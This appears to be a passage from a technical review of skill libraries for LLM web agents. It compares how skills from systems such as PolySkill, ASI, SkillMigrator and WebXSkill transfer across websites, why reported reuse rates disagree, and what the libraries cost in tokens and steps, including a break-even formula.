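The results were somewhat better for code-hosting sites. Skills from GitLab raised the success rate on GitHub from 66.7% to 71.5%, but skills from GitHub raised the rate on GitLab by only 1.3 points. An agent that explored both sites scored 66.2% on GitLab and 84.0% on GitHub. These scores were slightly higher than those with a library from either site alone, but the agent had twice as many iterations.

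Abstract classes may be more useful for keeping skills from different sites apart. In another experiment, agents learned on WebArena's shop, then on Amazon and then on Target. ASI's success rate on the first shop fell as its library grew, while PolySkill's stayed stable and ended 4.9 points higher. The functions added for the new shops probably made it harder for ASI's agent to pick the right one. Yu and colleagues describe the decline as forgetting, which is less likely because the agent doesn't change the underlying model's weights.

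### Why the reuse rates disagree

Yu and colleagues argue that success rates alone cannot show whether an agent used its skills, so they also measure reuse. Their main measure, skill reusability, is the share of stored skills that the agent calls at least once during the test. It differs from the usage rate, the share of tasks in which the agent calls any skill. If an agent has 50 skills and calls only `search_product`, but does so in every task, its skill reusability is 2% and its usage rate is 100%.

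The paper gives several figures for reuse:

- In the introduction, PolySkill's skill reusability on unseen websites is 31%, compared with less than 18% for earlier methods.
- In the discussion of earlier methods, the rate on unseen websites is less than 9% for ASI and less than 3% for SkillWeaver.
- In the results for WebArena's shop, PolySkill reaches 20.4%.
- In the conclusion, 73% of PolySkill's skills transfer to unseen websites, compared with less than 31% for earlier methods.

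The 20.4% is for a familiar site, so it doesn't conflict with the 31%. The figures for ASI and SkillWeaver come from a discussion of shopping tasks, and PolySkill's reuse between shops was also very low. The different tests could explain why earlier methods reach only 3% or 9% in one place and nearly 18% in another.

A table by He and colleagues, covering Mind2Web's unrelated sites, may explain the comparison of 31% with 18%. With fixed libraries, the reuse rate is 17.4% for ASI and 22.7% for PolySkill. When the agents keep learning, it is 23.6% for ASI and 31.0% for PolySkill. The introduction therefore seems to compare a PolySkill agent that was still learning with an ASI agent that was not. Under equal conditions, PolySkill's rate is about 1.3 times ASI's, not the 1.7 times that Yu and colleagues report. The table may not be an independent measurement, because its success rates for both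 systems are identical to Yu and colleagues'.

The 73% figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, and the 31% figure is better supported. The 73% can't be the same measure as the 31% in the introduction. The conclusion also gives 31% as the upper limit for earlier methods, although it was PolySkill's own rate.

Even that figure may overstate PolySkill's skill reuse. Yu and colleagues count `search_product` as one skill in a library, however many sites have their own version of it. If they count reuse the same way, a call on one site marks every version as reused, whereas ASI's functions for different sites count separately.

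### Matching the layout instead of the kind of site

PolySkill shares skills only within one kind of site, but unrelated sites can have similar pages. Posting on a forum and reporting a bug on GitLab both involve entering a title and some text, then pressing a button. SkillMigrator, the system in *Beyond Domains*, stores such routines without the original site's labels or element numbers. Each skill has a purpose, a general pattern of actions, a list of fields with synonyms for their names, and a simplified accessibility tree of the page where the agent learned it.

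To find a skill for a new page, SkillMigrator computes

score = *α* · (similarity of the text) + (1 − *α*) · (similarity of the layout), with *α* = 0.6

The layout similarity depends on how many changes would turn one page's tree into the other's. If the best score is below 0.20, the agent uses primitive actions rather than a skill. Otherwise, the system matches the skill's fields to those on the page. In one example, a skill from the forum fills in a product review in the shop's administration pages. It puts the post's title in the "Summary" field and the post's text in the "Review" field.

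With GPT-4.1 and a fixed skill library, SkillMigrator's reuse rate on Mind2Web's unrelated sites was 28.1%, and PolySkill's was 22.7%. SkillMigrator completed 59.4% of the tasks and PolySkill 60.1%, both below the 62.3% completed without skills. When the agents kept learning, SkillMigrator's reuse rate was 35.4% and it completed 63.0% of the tasks, while PolySkill completed 63.4%. SkillMigrator's extra reuse shortened the agent's work but did not help it complete more tasks than PolySkill.

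The layout comparison seems to help SkillMigrator choose suitable skills. Without it, the success rate with a fixed library fell from 59.4% to 55.8%. Pages with similar wording may need different actions, and text alone cannot distinguish them.

### WebArena's written steps on eleven live sites

The best result on unfamiliar sites comes from WebXSkill's guided mode, in which the agent follows written steps. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the skills from WebArena's sites and tested it on the 11 WebVoyager sites. Because the URLs no longer matched, the framework retrieved skills by comparing their descriptions with the task and the page.

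| Agent | Success rate on WebVoyager |
|---|---|
| No skills | 71.9% |
| No skills, up to three actions per step | 74.4% |
| Guided mode, skills from the test sites | 82.7% |
| Guided mode, skills from WebArena only | 85.1% |
| Calling functions from the test sites | 86.1% |

With WebArena's skills, the agent completed about 50 more tasks than the agent that could take three actions per step, and about 11 more than with written skills from the test sites. The 11-task difference may be due to chance, but if the benefit came from knowing a particular site, the test sites' own skills should have been clearly better.

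Wang and colleagues conclude that written guidance carries over to new websites but fixed scripts do not. Their experiment does not test the claim about scripts, because they did not run WebArena's functions as code on the WebVoyager sites. ASI's `search_product` shows that some code can carry over to a new site.

The results for individual sites suggest that much of the gain has little to do with knowledge of similar sites. Amazon, GitHub and Google Maps have close counterparts in WebArena. With skills, the agent completed 12 more tasks on these three sites than it did without them, and 50 more on the other eight. The largest gain was on the sports site ESPN, where the success rate rose from 59.1% to 93.2%. On Wolfram Alpha, which answers mathematical and factual questions, it rose from 65.2% to 84.8%. Practice on a shop, a forum and a map probably taught the agent little about either site.

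However, the agent already did well on Amazon and GitHub, so there was less room for improvement. On the three similar sites, the gain equals 57% of the tasks the agent failed without skills, compared with 45% on the other eight. Knowledge of similar sites may therefore have helped.

General browsing advice could explain the rest. WebArena's skills describe habits useful on almost any website, such as clearing a search field before typing or applying a filter before reading the results. The instructions for guided mode also tell the agent to look for the described elements, adapt if a step fails and use its own judgement. These instructions might help an agent even if the skills were irrelevant.

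On Online-Mind2Web, which covers many more sites, the benefit depended on the judge. With WebArena's skills, GPT-5 scored 7.0 points higher than the three-action agent when GPT-4.1 was the judge and 8.7 points higher with GPT-5.1, but 0.7 points lower with WebJudge. Averaged across the three judges, its score was 5.0 percentage points higher. This is a relative gain of 8.1%, which matches the improvement that Wang and colleagues report.

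Two controls would help separate the two explanations. One agent would get the same guided-mode instructions and the same number of skills, but with skills taken from pages unlike the one it is on. Another would get general browsing advice of the same length, written without reference to any site. If both did as well as the agent with WebArena's skills, the gain would come from the advice or the instructions. Researchers could also remove only the shopping skills. If success then fell on Amazon but not on ESPN, that would be good evidence that knowledge of one shop helps on another.

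## What a skill library costs in tokens and steps

Developers usually pay for a hosted language model by the token, which is a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes. A web agent uses most of its tokens to read pages, and a stored function can avoid some of that reading by replacing several actions with one call. But the library uses tokens too, and Hajimiri and colleagues point out that papers rarely report how many.

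### Where the costs arise

| Cost | When it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring and writing | Before use, or after each successful task | 160 iterations per site in SkillWeaver |
| Testing | For each new function | ASI repeats the whole task |
| Listing skills in the prompt | At every step | Up to 20 skills per page in WebXSkill, with guidance for every action |
| Choosing a skill | At every step or page | SkillAny has a model summarise the page first |
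| Recovering | After a failed call | The agent reads the error and carries out the routine by hand |
| Upkeep | After a site changes | Someone finds and repairs the broken functions |

In the *SkillGen* experiments, building a library for Mind2Web took 5.2 million tokens. Across benchmarks, each written skill cost about $8.20 on average at a small model's prices.

Listing skills takes far fewer tokens per step than loading their full instructions, but the agent has to read the list again at every step. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of 163 written skills for research agents. Their short descriptions take up 14,246 tokens, or about 87 each, while their complete instructions take up 482,506. An agent that kept all the descriptions in its prompt for ten steps would read about 142,000 tokens of them, more than any agent in Hajimiri and colleagues' main comparison used for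 an average WebArena task.

### How many steps skills save

In the ASI experiments, agents took an average of 5.0 steps per WebArena task with code skills, 5.6 without skills and 5.9 with AWM's written procedures. The savings were larger on the long tasks that Wang and colleagues designed, where ASI's agent needed an average of 9.5 fewer steps than the agent without skills and 5.6 fewer than AWM's. In the address-change task, ASI's agent needed 4 steps and AWM's needed 27, while the agent without skills failed after reaching its 50-step limit.

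WebXSkill saved fewer steps relative to the length of the task. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-5 averaged 9.3 steps when it called skills as functions (grounded mode), 10.5 when it followed their written steps (guided mode) and 10.4 with no skills. Guided mode can hardly save steps, because the agent still performs every action and also has to activate the skill. An agent with no library that could take up to three actions per step averaged 9.8, so just over half of grounded mode's saving was available without skills. On GitLab, grounded mode took more steps than the agent took without skills (13.0 compared with 11.6). When Wang and colleagues left out the test that removes faulty skills, grounded mode's overall average rose to 10.4, the same as with no skills.

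Step counts are also hard to compare because a step can be one click or a whole function. Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, recommends reporting how much work happens inside each call. Hajimiri and colleagues counted about 2.4 primitive actions per ASI function with Gemini 3 Flash, so a successful call typically saves one or two model calls. The average step count can also fall because an agent gives up early or quickly reports a wrong answer.

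### Why fewer steps can use more tokens

Suppose an agent without skills takes *n* steps and reads *t* tokens at each. With a library it takes only *m* steps, but the list of skills adds *d* tokens to each one. The library saves tokens only if

*m*(*t* + *d*) < *nt*, or equivalently *d*/*t* < *n*/*m* − 1

ASI takes 5.0 steps against 5.6, so if its skills make the average prompt more than 12% longer, the agent uses more tokens in total despite taking fewer steps. The limit is almost the same for WebXSkill, which takes 9.3 steps against 10.4. This calculation doesn't include building or testing anything.

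On Mind2Web, *SkillGen*'s written skill raised the average tokens per call from 4,482 to 5,919, an increase of 32%. An agent would have to make about a quarter fewer calls to keep its total token use the same.

Later steps usually use more tokens than earlier ones, although the calculation treats all steps as equal. *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?* (2026) explains that each model call takes the instructions and the history so far as input, so the input grows during a task. A function that replaces several actions late in a long task can therefore save more tokens than an estimate based on the average step.

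Lou and colleagues tested three frameworks on WebArena and found that giving agents stored functions generally increased token use in all three. The increase was largest for Hybrid-Agent, mainly because it has hundreds of interfaces per site. Hybrid-Agent also took more steps, because agents had to search for interfaces, choose among them and read their documentation. SkillWeaver's step count stayed about the same, since wrong calls added about as many steps as the functions saved on other tasks. Only WALT clearly reduced the number of steps, and it still tended to use more tokens.

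Higher token use can be worth paying for, as it was with Hybrid-Agent's interfaces, which greatly raised GPT-5's success rate.

### A plain agent with the same budget

A developer could also use the extra tokens to let an agent without skills work for longer. Hajimiri and colleagues compared this option with three methods that learn while working through the test tasks: AWM, ASI and ReasoningBank. They used three backbone models and 655 tasks across four WebArena sites, and ran every combination three times. Their token counts include all model calls for acting and for writing, testing and retrieving skills.

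The researchers couldn't match the token budgets exactly because token use varies by task and method. Instead, they allowed the three learning agents 10 steps per task and the plain agent 15. They also shortened the plain agent's pages with a simple program that removes repeated text from the accessibility tree, such as a button's label when it appears twice. The plain agent still used fewer tokens than the others in most tasks, though it used slightly more in a few.

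The table gives the success rates, with the average number of tokens per task in brackets.

| Agent | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen 3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent, 15 steps | 44.8% (73,600) | 32.7% (90,200) | 42.1% (95,500) |
| AWM | 39.3% (99,300) | 27.0% (88,500) | 38.0% (115,000) |
| ASI | 41.0% (107,300) | 29.0% (99,800) | 40.2% (125,800) |
| ReasoningBank | 39.3% (82,600) | 24.6% (81,000) | 37.0% (101,900) |

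The plain agent had the highest success rate with all three models and used the fewest tokens with two of them. With Gemini 3 Flash, it used about 164,000 tokens per completed task, compared with about 262,000 for ASI. Its lead over ASI in success rate was smallest with Qwen, at 2.0 points. It was ahead on all four sites, but on three of them the gap was smaller than the variation between runs.

Hajimiri and colleagues describe two ways that ASI's skill library adds tokens. With Gemini 3 Flash, writing, testing and retrieving skills took about 19,000 tokens per task. The stored skills also made the agent's own prompts longer. Not counting the 19,000, ASI's agent used about 88,000 tokens per task, while a plain agent with the same limit of 10 steps used 73,000 and was about as successful. Writing skills more efficiently would reduce only the first kind of overhead.

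The plain agent had five more steps than ASI's agent, which could explain why it won. Longer runs with Qwen on three of the sites help to test this, because they gave ASI's agent 15 steps too. It completed 47.4% of the tasks, the same share as the plain agent, but used 146,000 tokens per task instead of 93,000. The plain agent's shortened pages explain only part of that difference. When Hajimiri and colleagues also shortened ASI's pages, in a separate test on the shop, its token use with Qwen fell by less than 3%. ASI's library therefore seems to have added many tokens but made little difference to success.

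### Where skills still paid

Skills looked best in comparisons with a plain agent limited to 10 steps. With Gemini 3 Flash, AWM was 2.2 points ahead on the forum and ASI was about 4 points ahead on the shop's administration pages. With 15 steps, the plain agent matched AWM on the forum and did better than ASI on the administration pages, using fewer tokens in both cases. On the forum, the plain agent's success rate kept rising until about 25 steps, and up to that point it still used fewer tokens than AWM.

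The results were closer on WorkArena-L1, a set of office tasks on the ServiceNow business platform, which Hajimiri and colleagues tested only with Qwen. The plain agent and ReasoningBank both completed 55.6% of tasks, using 109,000 and 120,000 tokens per task, respectively. AWM used the fewest tokens, 103,000 per task, and completed 53.5%. That difference in completion rate is well within the variation between runs. ASI completed 48.5%. An operator who mainly wanted to reduce token use could reasonably choose AWM here.

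Hajimiri and colleagues expect skills to do better when tasks are more alike, when an agent works on the same sites for a long time, or when the sites have stable interfaces. They did not test libraries built in advance, such as SkillWeaver's or WALT's, where the work of building them can be spread over many later tasks. The WebXSkill results suggest that extra steps would not always be a good substitute for such a library. Every agent in those experiments had a limit of 30 steps, and GPT-5 without skills used only 10.4 on average, so it probably had little to gain from a higher limit. Its success rate was still 9.8 percentage points lower than with skills in grounded mode.

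Zhang cautions against treating earlier comparisons as invalid because they did not account for the budget. A developer deciding whether to switch on a skill module needs to know the effect of the whole module, including its extra computation, and a comparison with and without the module measures that. Hajimiri and colleagues study how best to use a limited number of tokens, which is a different question. Both kinds of result are useful, as long as papers report the computation used.

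Token counts are also an imperfect measure of cost. With prompt caching, many providers charge less for text that a prompt repeats from the previous call. In *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) found that caching cut an agent's price by a factor of eleven in one set of experiments on simulated everyday apps. A list of skills that stays the same from step to step is easy to cache, unlike a new page, so ASI's extra tokens may cost less than their number suggests.

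Learning skills while working also takes time. An agent that uses skills from one task in the next has to do the tasks in order, while an operator can run many copies of a plain agent at once. Agents can also run in parallel if their library no longer changes.

### When a library pays for itself

For a library built in advance, a simple formula gives the number of tasks *N* after which it has saved as many tokens as it cost:

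*N* = *C* / (*u* × *s* − *o*)

*C* is the number of tokens used to build and test the library. The usage rate *u* is the chance that a task uses a skill, and *s* is the average number of tokens saved when it does, counting both failed and successful calls. The overhead *o* is the number of tokens the library adds to every task, mainly for listing and choosing skills. If *u* × *s* is no larger than *o*, the library never saves enough tokens to make up for *C*, however long the agent uses it.

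Suppose a library takes 5 million tokens to build, saves 20,000 tokens in each task that uses a skill, and adds 4,000 tokens to every task.

| Usage rate | Net saving per task | Tasks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10,000 tokens | 500 |
| 35% | 3,000 tokens | 1,667 |
| 20% | none | never |

Halving the usage rate more than triples the number of tasks needed, because the overhead stays the same. The two higher rates are realistic, since they are close to GPT-5's usage rates in WebXSkill's framework with WebXSkill's own library and with SkillWeaver's. Stored functions that no task needs raise the number of tasks further, since they add to *C* and save nothing.

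The library also has to last long enough to save the tokens used to build it. At ten tasks a day, the first library in the table would break even after 50 days. If a redesign made it useless after 30 days, it would have saved only 3 million of the 5 million tokens used to build it. Repairs would use more tokens, and *Agentic Compilation* (2026) leaves them out of its cost model for web automation. In that model, an ordinary agent uses the language model to read every page in every run, while a stored workflow needs the language model only once, however often it runs. This is the best case for stored code, and it holds only while the pages stay the same.

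García-Carrasco and colleagues measured break-even points for something close to this best case. They turned recorded runs into fixed workflows for three kinds of request, such as moving one alarm and switching off the rest. Each workflow replaced the agent entirely and called a language model at most twice per run. Recording the runs and building the workflows cost $0.06 to $0.13 per kind of request, and the savings covered this cost after 31, 41 and 50 uses for the three kinds.

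A library for websites would probably take longer to break even than these workflows, which reached the apps through developers' interfaces and so didn't have to find buttons. Each workflow was also used for requests it was known to fit. Even with these advantages, none of the three broke even, because the benchmark supplied only 24 to 27 examples of each kind of request.

The formula counts only tokens, so it undervalues a library that helps an agent complete more tasks. An operator might pay for extra tokens if an employee had to do the work whenever the agent failed.
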